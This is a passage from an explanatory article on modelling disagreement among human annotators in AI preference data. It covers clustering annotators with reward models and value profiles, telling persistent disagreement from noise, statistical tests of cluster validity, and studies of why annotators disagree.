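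Yang and colleagues sorted edits into 24 categories, most of which combine an action (insert, delete or modify) with an object such as information, a reference or a link. The others include grammar, rephrasing and moving text. They also counted reverts, probable vandalism and edits outside articles, such as on discussion pages. They inferred the roles from 626,761 revisions that 38,520 registered editors made in December 2014.

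There were too many edits to label by hand, so they trained a classifier on 1,997 hand-labelled edits and used it to assign most of the categories. It assigned only 57.5 per cent of the labels it should have, and 73 per cent of the labels it did assign were correct. The roles therefore partly reflect the classifier's mistakes.

Yang and colleagues tried between 5 and 15 roles and chose eight because they judged those results the easiest to interpret. Two experts on Wikipedia then named the roles. To check how much information an editor's shares of the eight roles contained, the researchers used them to predict how many edits of each kind the editor had made. On average, the shares explained 56 per cent of the variation between editors, with common kinds of edit given more weight. The roles came from the same kinds of counts, so this result shows how well the roles summarise editors' behaviour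 more than how well they would predict future edits.

The average combines very different results for different kinds of edit. The roles explained 81 per cent of the variation in grammar edits and 62 per cent in added information, but less than 9 per cent in paraphrasing. The method may therefore work poorly on people who edit an assistant's answers, since most of the edits by Chakrabarty and colleagues' writers were replacements, a category that would include most rewordings.

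Yang and colleagues also tested whether the roles helped to predict how article quality changed over the next six months. A model using the articles' earlier quality and the amount of editing explained 21.9 per cent of the variation. Adding the eight roles increased this only slightly, to 22.4 per cent.

LDA produces a soft assignment that divides each editor's work among roles, so an editor with a 50 per cent share of the polishing role does half their work in that role. This differs from a 50 per cent probability of belonging to a polishing cluster, which would mean that the editor has only one role and the analyst is 50 per cent sure it is polishing.

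### Fitting clusters and reward models together

With comparison data, an analyst can fit a reward model for each cluster while deciding who belongs to it. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, choose K reward models that maximise

Σᵢ maxₖ Σⱼ log Pₖ(oᵢⱼ)

Here oᵢⱼ is annotator i's choice in their jth comparison, and Pₖ(oᵢⱼ) is the probability of that choice under reward model k. This probability can come from the Bradley–Terry formula. For each annotator, the inner sum measures how well a model predicts all their choices, and the maximum keeps the best model's total.

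This method has the same structure as k-means, with reward models in place of centres and prediction errors in place of distances. One way to fit it is to assign each annotator to the model that best predicts their choices, retrain each model on its own annotators' data, and repeat. Park and colleagues use everyone's data to learn a common representation of the texts, so the clusters' reward models differ only in how they weight its features, and less has to be learned for each cluster. The method produces K reward models and an assistant trained on each, and it assigns each annotator to exactly one cluster.

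To see how one assignment works, suppose an annotator has made five choices, and two reward models give those choices the following probabilities:

| | Choice 1 | Choice 2 | Choice 3 | Choice 4 | Choice 5 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.101 |
| Model 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.078 |

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the annotator goes to model 1, which has the larger product. But the margin is small. If both clusters were equally likely before the annotator made any choices, the probability that they belong with model 1 is

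0.1008 / (0.1008 + 0.0778) ≈ 0.56

Hard assignment trains model 1 on all five choices at full weight, despite this uncertainty. Soft assignment would give the choices a weight of 0.56 in training model 1 and 0.44 in training model 2. These weights also depend on the relative sizes of the clusters. If 60 per cent of annotators belonged with model 2, the probability that this annotator did too would be 0.54. Starting from equal odds, it would take about 57 choices in total to reach 95 per cent confidence in model 1, if later choices kept favouring it at the same average rate.

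Annotators don't need to have compared the same answers, because the method scores each person only on their own choices. It needs enough choices from each person, and the analyst has to pick K, the number of clusters. Park and colleagues prove an upper bound on how much worse the resulting assistants could be than the best assistant for each annotator. As K increases, one part of the bound grows because the data has to support more reward models, while another part shrinks because smaller clusters can match their members more closely. The theorem describes this trade-off, but in practice it can't be used to choose the best K.

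The bound also improves more slowly with extra data than their bound for a method that gives every annotator their own weights. Park and colleagues attribute this mainly to the proof, which has to cover every possible assignment of people to clusters. The slower improvement doesn't show that clustering would do worse in practice.

Their experiment used the same collection of Reddit summaries that Shashidhar and colleagues later used. They kept the five workers who had made the most comparisons, with 5,373 training comparisons from each, and fitted two clusters. With Llama 3 8B as the underlying model, the clustered reward models predicted the workers' choices on a validation set significantly better than a pooled one did. This is better evidence than the 21-worker study provides, but most annotators make far fewer than 5,000 comparisons, and five people can't show how a crowd of hundreds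 would divide.

### Clustering with written value profiles

Sorensen and colleagues use a similar objective but replace the reward models with written descriptions of people's values. They give a language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, some of a person's ratings and ask it to infer a value profile, which might include phrases such as "High tolerance for offensive language". A second model, the decoder, is a version of Gemma 2 9B that they trained on people's ratings. It takes a profile and an item and gives a probability for each possible rating.

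The clustering algorithm has five steps:

1. Pick 100 value profiles at random as candidates.
2. Run the decoder on every item with every candidate profile, and store the probabilities in a table.
3. For each person and each candidate, look up the probabilities of the ratings that the person actually gave, and add up their negative logarithms. The total is the loss, and a low loss means that the profile predicts the person well.
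4. Find the K candidates that give the lowest total loss when each person is assigned to their best one. There are about 186 billion ways to choose eight profiles from 100, so the algorithm starts with K profiles and swaps one at a time for the best replacement, until no swap helps.
5. Assign each new person to the profile with the lowest loss on the ratings they have already given.

Unlike agreement-based clustering, this method never compares two people directly, so they don't need to have rated the same items. Suppose one person has only rated jokes about religion, another has only rated insults between football fans, and both found almost everything harmless. Kappa can't be calculated for them, but the decoder can estimate how someone with a high tolerance for offensive language would rate the jokes and the insults. If the estimates match both people's actual ratings, they can join the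 same cluster.

The method therefore depends on the decoder correctly predicting what a profile implies for each item. If it wrongly predicts that tolerant people object to religious jokes, the first person may end up in the wrong cluster. Building the table can also take a lot of computation. A dataset with 990 items and 100 candidates needs 99,000 predictions, although finding the clusters afterwards only requires looking up numbers in the table.

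Sorensen and colleagues measure the results by usable information, which is how much a description of a person reduces the decoder's average loss on ratings it has not seen. For example, the loss might be 0.90 when the decoder knows nothing about the person, 0.80 when it has their other ratings as examples, and 0.84 when it has only their cluster's profile. The ratings then reduce the loss by 0.10 and the profile by 0.06, so the profile keeps 60 per cent of the ratings' usable information. They tested this on people whose ratings they had not used to train the decoder or choose the clusters.

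The study used six datasets but focused on the four largest. DICES contains judgments about the safety of chatbot conversations, and OpinionQA contains answers to an American opinion survey. The other two cover hate speech and moral judgments. Individual profiles kept more than 70 per cent of the usable information in all four.

Two clusters kept 60 per cent on DICES and 51 per cent on OpinionQA, and eight clusters performed about as well as individual profiles. On the hate speech and moral judgment datasets, clusters kept at least 20 per cent but were much less predictive than individual profiles. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that people's disagreements in these datasets may be harder to categorise, but say they can't easily rule out that the algorithm failed to find the best clusters. We can also learn little about groups of people from the moral judgments, because the "raters" in that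 dataset are individual values, rights and duties.

A few clusters can summarise a crowd well even if it has no natural divisions, so the impressive result on DICES doesn't mean that there are two kinds of people. The two profiles mainly describe high and low sensitivity to toxic language, which could vary continuously. If people were spread along a bell curve with no groups, splitting them in the middle would keep about 64 per cent of the variance between them, and eight well-chosen groups would keep about 97 per cent. This comparison is rough because variance isn't the same as usable information.

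PRISM, where people choose between chatbot replies, is the dataset most relevant to training assistants. Its clusters seem plausible, with profiles such as "Appreciates simplicity" and "Appreciates nuanced and comprehensive answers". But the researchers used only about 8,000 PRISM comparisons and warn that the results are noisier than for the large datasets.

### Are behavioural clusters better than demographic groups?

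Sorensen and colleagues compared their clusters with the most predictive single demographic question in each of the three large datasets that included demographics. On DICES, two clusters predicted ratings better than grouping people by country. Four clusters did better than grouping people by how religious they were on the hate speech data, and by political ideology on OpinionQA. In each case there were no more clusters than demographic groups, so the clusters' advantage didn't come from dividing people more finely.

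The clusters had another advantage, though, because the algorithm chose them for how well they predicted ratings and assigned each new person using that person's past ratings. Assigning someone to a demographic group only requires a questionnaire answer. A developer with no feedback from a new user can't place them in a behavioural cluster, but may know which country they are in.

On DICES, the clusters had almost the same demographic make-up, so they captured differences that the demographic questions did not. On OpinionQA, one cluster consisted almost entirely of self-described conservatives and another mostly of liberals. The algorithm was not given anyone's stated ideology, but the clusters it formed from their survey answers largely matched it.

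OpinionQA was also the exception when the researchers gave the decoder all of a person's demographic information at once. On the other datasets, this generally produced only small, statistically insignificant improvements, and value profiles contained more usable information. On OpinionQA, four clusters did better than ideology alone, but the full set of demographic answers was more informative than even individual value profiles, mainly because it included political affiliation.

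This exception is less surprising given that people who call themselves conservative are already summarising their opinions. It is much weaker evidence that traits such as age or gender would predict what someone wants from an assistant. Developers can also combine the two kinds of information, and the decoder generally predicted best when it had both.

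## How can a real group be told from noise?

If annotators disagree only because each of them is inconsistent, there are no groups to find. An analyst therefore needs to know how much of the disagreement lasts, and can find out by asking the same people again. One round of votes isn't enough to tell, as the example of the 60/40 crowd showed.

### Measuring persistent disagreement

Saravanan and colleagues treat one question at a time. They score a choice of answer A as +1 and a choice of answer B as −1. An annotator's leaning, m, is the average score their choices would get if they answered the question over and over. It is 1 for someone who always picks A, −1 for someone who always picks B, and 0 for someone who picks each half the time.

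The model describes the crowd with three numbers. The first, μ, is the average leaning. The second, τ, is the variance of leanings between people, which measures their persistent disagreement. The third, α, is the share of answers that would be "no preference" if the form allowed it. The model assumes that people with no preference choose either option with equal probability when the form makes them choose.

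Anonymous forced choices determine μ and nothing else. If 70 per cent of annotators choose A, μ is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Saravanan and colleagues prove that α and τ can then take any values of zero or more that satisfy

α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

Here that means hidden ties could make up from 0 to 60 per cent of the answers, and τ could be anywhere from 0 to 0.84. Collecting more votes of the same kind doesn't narrow either range.

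Asking some annotators the same question twice determines τ, through a simple identity:

(how often two people disagree) − (how often one person disagrees with themselves) = τ/2

Two answers scored +1 or −1 differ with probability (1 − their average product)/2. For two different people, the average product is μ². For one person asked twice, it is the average of m², which is μ² + τ by the definition of variance. The probability of differing is therefore τ/2 higher for two different people than for one person asked twice.

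In the 70/30 crowd, two randomly chosen people disagree 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42 per cent of the time. Suppose that one person asked twice disagrees with themselves 20 per cent of the time. Then

τ = 2 × (0.42 − 0.20) = 0.44

The largest possible value is 0.84, so lasting differences between people account for about half of the variation in single answers.

Even so, we don't know why some people answer inconsistently. Two different crowds could both give 70 per cent for A and a self-disagreement rate of 20 per cent. In the first, 76 per cent prefer A and 24 per cent prefer B, and everyone accidentally picks the answer they don't prefer about 11 per cent of the time. In the second, 50 per cent always pick A, 10 per cent always pick B, and 40 per cent have no preference and choose at random. A "no preference" button would separate the two, because nobody in the first crowd would press it and 40 per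 cent of the second would. In the model, abstentions determine α, but it takes both abstentions and repeats to determine all three numbers.

People who have such a button use it at very different rates. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) reports that among experts making aesthetic comparisons, some never declared a tie and one did so 25.7 per cent of the time. Although these experts were not comparing an assistant's answers, the results suggest that a forced choice can hide many ties and that pressing the button is partly a personal habit.

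### How many repeats, and under what assumptions?

If 100 annotators answer the question twice and 20 of them change their answer, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the self-disagreement rate is roughly 12 to 28 per cent. That puts τ between about 0.28 and 0.60, enough to show that some of the disagreement lasts. The identity also holds for averages over many questions, so a developer who only needs an overall figure can repeat a few questions per person.

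Deciding how to handle each question separately takes more data. Saravanan and colleagues simulated questions with noise to average out, lasting disagreement to personalise for, or hidden ties to ask about. For each question, they used 512 anonymous votes, plus up to 64 repeated answers and 64 answers with abstention allowed. A rule using only the anonymous votes did little better than guessing. Adding the repeated answers revealed lasting disagreement, but ties still could not be told from noise. Adding the answers with abstention instead revealed ties, but lasting disagreement could not be told from noise. The rule needed both additions to identify all three kinds reliably.

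The formal guarantee requires much more data than the simulation. For one of the simulated questions, guaranteeing the right decision with 95 per cent probability takes about 9,000 repeated pairs and 36,000 anonymous votes. Such guarantees cover the worst case, so a real project would probably need far fewer. But all the tests use synthetic crowds built directly from the proofs, so they can't show how well the method works on people.

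The model assumes that each annotator has a stable type and that their two answers are independent given that type. Someone who remembers their first answer may repeat it to be consistent, which lowers the self-disagreement rate and makes τ look too large. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers the possibility that an annotator's labels may shift with their state during the work. If a tired annotator gives both answers in the same evening, the effects of tiredness will look like a lasting preference. Leaving time between the answers helps with both problems, although after weeks or months the person's preference may really have changed.

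An annotator with no view might always click the answer on the left instead of choosing at random. If the same comparison is repeated with the answers in the same order, they will look like someone with a firm preference. Swapping the order the second time would make them disagree with themselves.

Annotators' inconsistency is too large to ignore. Ghafouri and colleagues compared the scores each person gave to pairs of similar prompts. The median PRISM annotator gave scores at least 15 points apart, out of 100, on more than half of their pairs. In a dataset of harm ratings, the median annotator did so on about a third. The prompts in each pair were only similar, so some of the differences may be reasonable, and the rates can't be used directly in the identity.

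Both rates in the identity also have to come from the same people answering the same questions. OpenAI's contractors disagreed with one another 27.4 per cent of the time, while the ten people who repeated their comparisons after three days changed 32 per cent of their answers. These rates come from two studies with different people and different tasks, and using them together in the identity would give a τ of about −0.09, which is impossible because a variance cannot be negative.

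The same subtraction works for edit histograms if annotators edit the same drafts twice. The average squared distance between two people's histograms, minus the average squared distance between two histograms by the same person, is twice the variance between people.

### Lasting disagreement without groups

A large τ shows that people differ, but they can differ without forming groups. If people's probabilities of picking A are spread evenly from 0 to 1, τ is one third. It is also about one third if people form two equal camps, one picking A 79 per cent of the time and the other 21 per cent. Both crowds split 50/50 on the question overall, and in both, a randomly chosen person asked twice gives different answers about a third of the time.

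A third answer from each person wouldn't separate the two crowds either. The results first differ at the fourth answer, and only slightly. In the evenly spread crowd, 20.0 per cent of people would pick A all four times, compared with 19.4 per cent in the crowd with two camps. Few annotators would be willing to answer the same question often enough to reveal the difference. An analyst looking for groups therefore has to use each person's answers to many different questions.

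Nor does a large τ have to come from differences in taste, since annotators who read "helpful" in different ways would produce one too.

### Can anonymous data reveal groups?

In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove a limit on what developers can learn from datasets that don't record who made each choice. In their model, each type of user has their own scores for the answers, and each user chooses by a rule such as the Bradley–Terry formula. They show that, without information about the annotators, no M-estimator can consistently estimate the variance, across users, of the gap between two answers' scores. An M-estimator chooses its estimate by minimising a total error over the data, as most practical learning methods do. A consistent estimate gets as close as you like to the truth as the data grows.

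In one of their examples, everyone gives the first answer a score of 0.5. Ninety per cent of users give the second answer a score of 1, but the other 10 per cent find it offensive and give it −10. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the second answer wins 56 per cent of the votes. It would also win 56 per cent if every user scored it 0.24 higher than the first. Anonymous votes on these two answers therefore look the same for both crowds, although the variance of the gap between the scores is about 10.9 in the first crowd and 0 in the second.

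The right decision also differs between the two crowds, because the first answer has the higher average score across users in the divided crowd and the second has the higher average in the united one. Shirali and colleagues prove that the ranking by average score can't be learned from anonymous data either.

They get around this by recording which pairs of choices came from the same person. The two choices can be about different questions, unlike Saravanan and colleagues' repeats. A model learns to predict how often one person would make both of two given choices, and the researchers use it to work out what would happen if someone answered the same question twice. This avoids asking anyone the same question twice, but the result depends on the model generalising correctly to repeats, which its training data may not include.

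This estimate of the variance is also approximate, because the formula assumes that individual gaps are not too far from the average. For the crowd with the offended minority, it gives a variance of about 0.67 instead of 10.9, even if the average gap is known exactly. Linked choices would still show that this crowd is divided, but the formula would badly understate how strongly the minority feels.

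An earlier result seems to contradict this. Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, simulated two annotators comparing coffees at different temperatures. One likes iced coffee and the other likes it hot, and the data doesn't record who made each choice. A model that assumed a single annotator learned to serve lukewarm coffee, which neither wants. A model that assumed two annotators recovered both sets of preferences, even without data on who made each choice.

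A mixture of two kinds of Bradley–Terry annotator can produce choice rates across several comparisons that no single Bradley–Terry annotator would produce. Suppose 40 per cent of people give iced coffee a score of 4 and hot and lukewarm coffee 0, while 60 per cent give hot coffee 4 and iced and lukewarm 0. Iced then beats lukewarm 69.3 per cent of the time, and hot beats lukewarm 78.9 per cent of the time. If everyone had the same scores and followed the Bradley–Terry formula, those two rates would mean that hot beats iced 62.4 per cent of the time. In the mixed crowd it does so only 59.6 per cent of the time. An analyst who is sure that every individual follows the formula can conclude from this gap that there is more than one kind of person.

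It is hard to be that certain. If everyone were the same kind of person, but their choices departed slightly from the formula, the result could still be 59.6 per cent. Two real camps can also leave no trace in the results. If the camps in this example were the same size, all three results would fit a single person who likes iced and hot coffee equally and dislikes it lukewarm.

The results don't conflict, because they rest on different assumptions. Saravanan and colleagues assume almost nothing about how a person's choices on different questions are related. Shirali and colleagues' result covers estimation in general, without a known number of types, and they say that extra assumptions might make it possible to identify types from anonymous data. Dumoulin and colleagues assumed exactly two annotators, each following a known formula, and both assumptions were true in their simulation.

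The paper describes the general problem as difficult and open. Its method needs the right number of clusters in advance, and it failed when moved from a coffee example to a language model with two simulated annotators, one who liked short sentences and one who liked long ones. Recording a pseudonymous ID for each annotator is much easier than recovering groups without one.

### Why k-means always finds something

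With IDs, an analyst can cluster annotators, but then has to check whether the clusters are real groups. Suppose 200 annotators each have a share of edits that are deletions, and these shares follow a bell curve with a mean of 30 per cent and a standard deviation of 10 points. There are no groups here, but k-means with K set to 2 will still split the annotators near the middle, into "light deleters" who average 22 per cent and "heavy deleters" who average 38 per cent.

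A t-test comparing the two clusters would give a statistic of about 19, when 2 is usually enough to call a difference significant. The test is invalid because k-means has already split the data to make the clusters as different as it can on the same numbers. A significant difference on the features used to form the clusters is therefore not evidence that the clusters are real.

The usual ways to choose K don't solve this. One is to plot the sum that k-means minimises and look for an "elbow", the point after which more clusters bring little improvement. For the bell curve, two clusters reduce the sum to 36 per cent of its one-cluster value, three to 19 per cent and four to 12 per cent. Many analysts would see an elbow at two or three.

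Another method is the silhouette score. For each annotator, let a be their average distance to the other members of their cluster and b their average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The score is (b − a)/max(a, b), and a value near 1 means that the annotator is much closer to their own cluster. The analyst picks the K with the highest average score. But the score requires at least two clusters, so an analyst who picks K this way can never conclude that there is only one group.

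### Comparing the clusters with crowds that have no groups

A better test is to run the whole procedure, including the choice of K, on many artificial datasets without groups, and count how often it finds clusters at least as tight as those in the real data. If this happens in 12 of 999 artificial datasets, the p-value is (12 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.013.

The result depends on how the analyst makes the artificial crowd. If everyone has answered the same questions, the analyst can shuffle the answers to each question among the annotators. This keeps each question's split, such as 70/30 or 50/50, but removes any connection between one person's answers. With edit histograms, the analyst can pool everyone's edits and redistribute them at random, as with B and C, preferably keeping all the edits from one answer together.

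If the real clusters are tighter than the shuffled ones, people differ in some consistent way. That isn't evidence of groups, because the bell curve of deleters would also pass this test, given enough edits per person. To test for groups, the analyst needs to compare the real data with artificial crowds in which people differ as much as they really do but vary smoothly. A simple way to make these crowds is to draw them from a bell-shaped distribution with the same averages and correlations as the real data. If the real clusters are tighter than the ones in these crowds, that is much better evidence of groups, though data with some other smooth shape might also produce such clusters.

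Neither comparison shows what the differences are about. When the experts in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* gave scores from 1 to 5, the share of 1s and 5s ranged from 10 per cent for one annotator to 81 per cent for another. Clustering their raw scores could easily separate people who use the ends of the scale from people who avoid them. That difference would be real and consistent, but it wouldn't mean that the two groups liked different things.

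### Do the same clusters come back?

An analyst can also repeat the clustering on slightly different data. Clustering a new sample of annotators, drawn from the original list with repeats allowed, shows whether the clusters depend on who happened to take part. The analyst can also split each person's feedback randomly into halves and cluster each half separately, to check whether there was enough feedback to place each person in a cluster.

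The adjusted Rand index measures how well two groupings of the same people agree. It looks at every pair of people and asks whether both groupings put them together. If the first grouping has clusters of sizes aᵢ, the second has clusters of sizes bⱼ, and nᵢⱼ people are in cluster i of the first and cluster j of the second, then

ARI = (S − E) / ((P + Q)/2 − E)

where

S = Σᵢⱼ C(nᵢⱼ, 2), P = Σᵢ C(aᵢ, 2), Q = Σⱼ C(bⱼ, 2), E = PQ / C(n, 2)

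Here n is the total number of people, and C(x, 2) = x(x − 1)/2 is the number of pairs among x people. S is the number of pairs that both groupings place in the same cluster, and E is the value of S expected by chance. The index is 1 for identical groupings and averages 0 for random ones. Renaming the clusters doesn't change it, which is useful because k-means numbers them arbitrarily.

For example, suppose that two runs each divide 20 annotators into two clusters of ten. Eight members of each cluster stay together in the second run, and two switch. Then S = 28 + 1 + 1 + 28 = 58, P and Q are both 90, and E = 90 × 90/190 ≈ 42.6, so

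ARI = (58 − 42.6) / (90 − 42.6) ≈ 0.32

Sixteen of the 20 annotators stayed in the same cluster across both runs, but the other four would get a different assistant depending on which run the developer used. If the second run had split each cluster five and five, the index would be about −0.06.

A low index is a clear warning that the groups may be noise, but a high index is weaker evidence that they are real, because k-means can also split a smooth crowd with no separate groups in the same place every time. In the crowd of 200 deleters, refitting k-means on a new sample would typically move the boundary by about a tenth of a standard deviation. About 4 per cent of annotators would change sides, giving an index of around 0.85. The analyst should therefore compare the real index with the index for smooth artificial crowds, as with the tightness of the clusters.

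### Predicting feedback that the clustering never used

For a developer who wants to personalise, the most useful test is whether clusters predict new feedback. The analyst sets aside some of each person's choices, forms the clusters and trains the models on the rest, and then predicts the held-out choices. Noise in the training choices won't help with this prediction. The analyst must set the held-out choices aside before learning any embeddings or choosing the number of clusters, or information about those choices will leak into the clusters.

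The score needs several comparisons. The pooled model should be tested on the same choices as the cluster models, with results shown for each cluster, because one cluster may be easier to predict. Models trained on random groups of the same sizes show how much of any gain comes from having several models. A model that places each person on a continuous scale is also worth trying. If it predicts as well as the cluster models, the groups may be a convenient summary with no real boundary between them.

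The confidence interval should come from resampling people rather than individual choices, since one person's choices tend to resemble each other. Fifty thousand choices by 21 people can give a precise estimate for those 21, but 21 people are still a small sample of annotators. To test whether the clusters apply to anyone else, the analyst has to leave some people out entirely when forming the clusters, then assign each of them to a cluster using a few of their choices and predict the rest.

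### Applying the tests to 21 workers

Shashidhar and colleagues tested their models on held-out choices and concluded that the personalised models were better aligned with each group. They based this on scores of 53.2 and 52.7 per cent for the groups, against 52.1 for the pooled model.

Suppose each group's model was tested on its own members' choices and the pooled model on everyone's. Whatever the sizes of the groups, the two group models together got between 52.7 and 53.2 per cent of the choices right, which is 0.6 to 1.1 points better than the pooled model. But only one group may have benefited. If the first group made 60 per cent of the test choices, the pooled model could have scored 53.5 per cent on that group and 50.1 per cent on the other. The first group would then have been slightly better off with the pooled model. The paper doesn't give the pooled model's score for each group,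 so we can't rule this out.

The paper gives neither error bars nor the number of test choices, so readers can only estimate the margin of error. The full dataset of 40 workers had about 150,000 comparisons, and the researchers used 30 per cent of their data for testing, so there were at most about 45,000 test choices. With that many, the margin of error on the pooled score would be about half a point, even if every choice were independent. With 5,000 it would be 1.4 points, which is more than the whole improvement. A second training run with different random starting values might also change the scores by a few tenths of a point, and the paper reports only one run of each model.

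Chance could explain the seven extreme similarities among the 21 workers' vectors. It could also explain the similarity of −0.73, the most extreme that the researchers list from a run with all 40 workers and 16 numbers in each vector. Forty workers make 780 pairs, and if the vectors were random, there would be about an even chance that at least one pair had a similarity at least that extreme.

This doesn't prove that the groups are unreal. Vectors that describe people's tastes accurately can be as spread out as random ones, so a normal-looking set of similarities isn't evidence against the groups. The reward models were also poor at detecting differences in taste, since even the best beat guessing by only about three points. Park and colleagues' better result with five of the most active workers in the same collection suggests that there may be differences to find.

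The data could support a much stronger test. The 40 workers made 3,750 comparisons each on average, so the researchers could split each person's choices in half, learn the vectors separately from each half, divide the workers into two groups both times, and measure how well the two groupings agree with the adjusted Rand index. They could also divide the workers at random 19 times into groups of the same sizes as the real ones, and train a reward model on each group, which would take 38 extra models. If the real groups' models predicted held-out choices better than those from all 19 random divisions, the p-value would be 1/20, or 0.05.

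## Do people who behave alike want the same thing?

Suppose three annotators edit the same ten-sentence answer, in which five sentences are false. Ruth dislikes long answers and deletes the last five sentences. Sam deletes the five false ones. Tess is short of time and deletes five she hasn't been able to check. If they treat every answer this way, all three delete half the text and change nothing else, so their edit histograms are identical.

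A developer should respond to each of them differently. Ruth needs shorter answers, while Sam needs accurate ones, which can be as long as before. Tess's edits show little about what she wants, so the developer should give her more time or leave her edits out of the training data. Suppose the developer puts all three in one cluster and trains a model to write five sentences instead of ten. This suits Ruth, but if half of the sentences are still false, Sam still has to delete half of every answer.

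People can also make different edits for the same reason. Suppose three annotators doubt a model's claim that a museum is "the most visited in Europe". One deletes the claim, another changes it to "one of the most visited", and the third adds a note that the figures are out of date. Their histograms record a deletion, a rewording and an addition, so an analyst could put them in three clusters, although they all want the assistant to be more careful with its claims. Similarly, two of Chakrabarty and colleagues' writers made different edits to the phrase they both disliked.

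### What annotators disagree about

*Diverging Preferences* examines why annotators disagree about which of two answers is better. It uses two datasets, MultiPref, where four people judged each pair of answers, and HelpSteer2, where three to five did. It counts annotators as divided on a pair if they favoured different answers, unless every preference was only slight. Annotators were divided on about 39 per cent of the pairs in MultiPref and 24 per cent in HelpSteer2.

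The researchers read samples of these pairs and sorted the causes of disagreement into four classes. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100 per cent:

| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task underspecification | The prompt has more than one valid reading | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | 20% | 32% |
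| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | The model's capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One answer complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both answers refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False claims or broken output | 14% | 24% |

Length was the most common cause in both datasets. It could also keep annotators in the same cluster across topics, since someone who prefers a short answer about jewellery may well prefer a short one about cooking.

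Disagreements over unclear prompts are less likely to carry over to other prompts. One HelpSteer2 prompt told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One answer described the server in the first person, while the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input. An annotator's choice between them depends on what they think the user wanted, and it is a poor guide to how they would interpret a different prompt. Training the assistant to ask users what they meant would probably help more than training a separate model for each group of annotators. Annotators may also disagree because one missed a mistake that another caught.

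So annotators can choose the same answer for reasons as different as Ruth's, Sam's and Tess's. The mix of reasons also depends on the prompts. Disagreements about how a model should refuse were common in MultiPref but absent from the HelpSteer2 sample, so the same people might form different clusters in the two datasets.

The researchers conclude that most disagreements come from individual tastes and perspectives rather than mistakes. This is plausible, but they inferred the causes from the answers instead of asking the annotators. In their example of a disagreement about length, a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace is a better gift, and the two answers have 356 and 53 words. The shorter answer also says it depends on personal preference, so an annotator might have rejected it for dodging the question. When three of the researchers coded the same 50 pairs from each dataset, their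 agreement was only moderate, with a kappa of just under 0.6. They also had no repeated answers, which the identity for persistent disagreement requires, so inconsistent annotators may account for some of the divided votes.

### Changing the format of the question

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 students label 720 conversations from an Anthropic dataset in two formats. Each conversation had two possible replies. In one format, the students rated each reply from 1 to 5. In the other, they picked the better reply, or neither, and recorded how much better it was. Two students labelled each conversation, and the same students used both formats, at different times and with the items reshuffled. The instructions asked about "quality" and deliberately didn't define it.

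Changing the feedback format altered the students' verdicts about as often as changing the student did. Two students reached the same verdict (first reply, second reply or neither) 59 per cent of the time when they compared the replies directly, and 54 per cent of the time when the researchers inferred the verdicts from their ratings. An individual student reached the same verdict in both formats 60 per cent of the time.

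Most of these changes were to or from "neither". The same student favoured opposite replies in the two formats 12 per cent of the time, while two different students using the same format did so 14 to 19 per cent of the time. These rates are still close enough to make it doubtful that one set of choices records each person's taste.

The students also disagreed about different conversations in the two formats. Dsouza and Kovatchev measured how far apart the two students' labels were for each conversation, and this distance had a correlation of only 0.2 between formats. They conclude that disagreement depends more on the design of the task than on the individual conversations. However, each student used each format only once, so we can't tell whether the format changed their answers or they would have answered differently the second time anyway. To separate these explanations, some students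 would need to repeat the task in the same format.

The only kinds of annotator the study compared were the students and language models of up to 8 billion parameters, so it doesn't show whether one group of people disagrees about different things from another. The models had trouble with almost entirely different items from the students, which is a reason to be careful with studies that use models to simulate annotators.

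### Did the annotator have a preference at all?

Feedback can also lack any preference behind it. Ghafouri and colleagues place responses on a spectrum, from those that carry no information about what the annotator values to those that express a genuine preference. They used it to classify the 44 inconsistent repeats from PRISM:

| Type | Example, with one person's scores | Cases | Suggested treatment |
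|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | A polite reply to a thank-you: 100 and 50 | 25 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | 14 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artefact | A reply that only repeats the user's question: 47 and 1 | 4 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
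| Genuine but unsettled preference | A reply agreeing that someone who leads an insurrection isn't a good person: 63 and 85 | 1 | Use it for training |

The political scientist Philip Converse introduced the idea of a non-attitude. In 1964 he reported that many people gave nearly unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart, which suggested that they had no opinion to report. A constructed preference is one that a person forms while answering, from whatever considerations come to mind. The same person might find the answer about Kanye West balanced on one occasion and evasive on another. Each judgment gives some information about which considerations matter to the person, but it may not predict their next answer.

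The counts don't show how common each type is in ordinary feedback, because the researchers only examined inconsistent scores. This also makes it unsurprising that they found just one genuine preference. They had to judge from the content whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about it, and they classified all 18 inconsistent cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes. But some people find a chirpy greeting irritating, and their score may depend on what they wanted from the chatbot that day.

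Ghafouri and colleagues propose four tests to place a response on the spectrum:

- Show the same item again later. Very different answers suggest a non-attitude.
- Reword the item without changing its meaning. Different answers suggest a constructed preference.
- Swap the order of the two answers. If the annotator's choice changes, they may be taking a shortcut, such as always picking the first answer.
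- Ask about several items that involve the same value. Conflicting answers suggest that the annotator has no position or hasn't settled on one.

Ruth and Sam could pass all four tests, because each has a stable reason for deleting text. The tests can show whether an annotator responds consistently, but not what they are responding to. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit for annotators who each interpret "helpful" consistently but differently from one another, and recommend interviewing them or looking for items on which groups differ.

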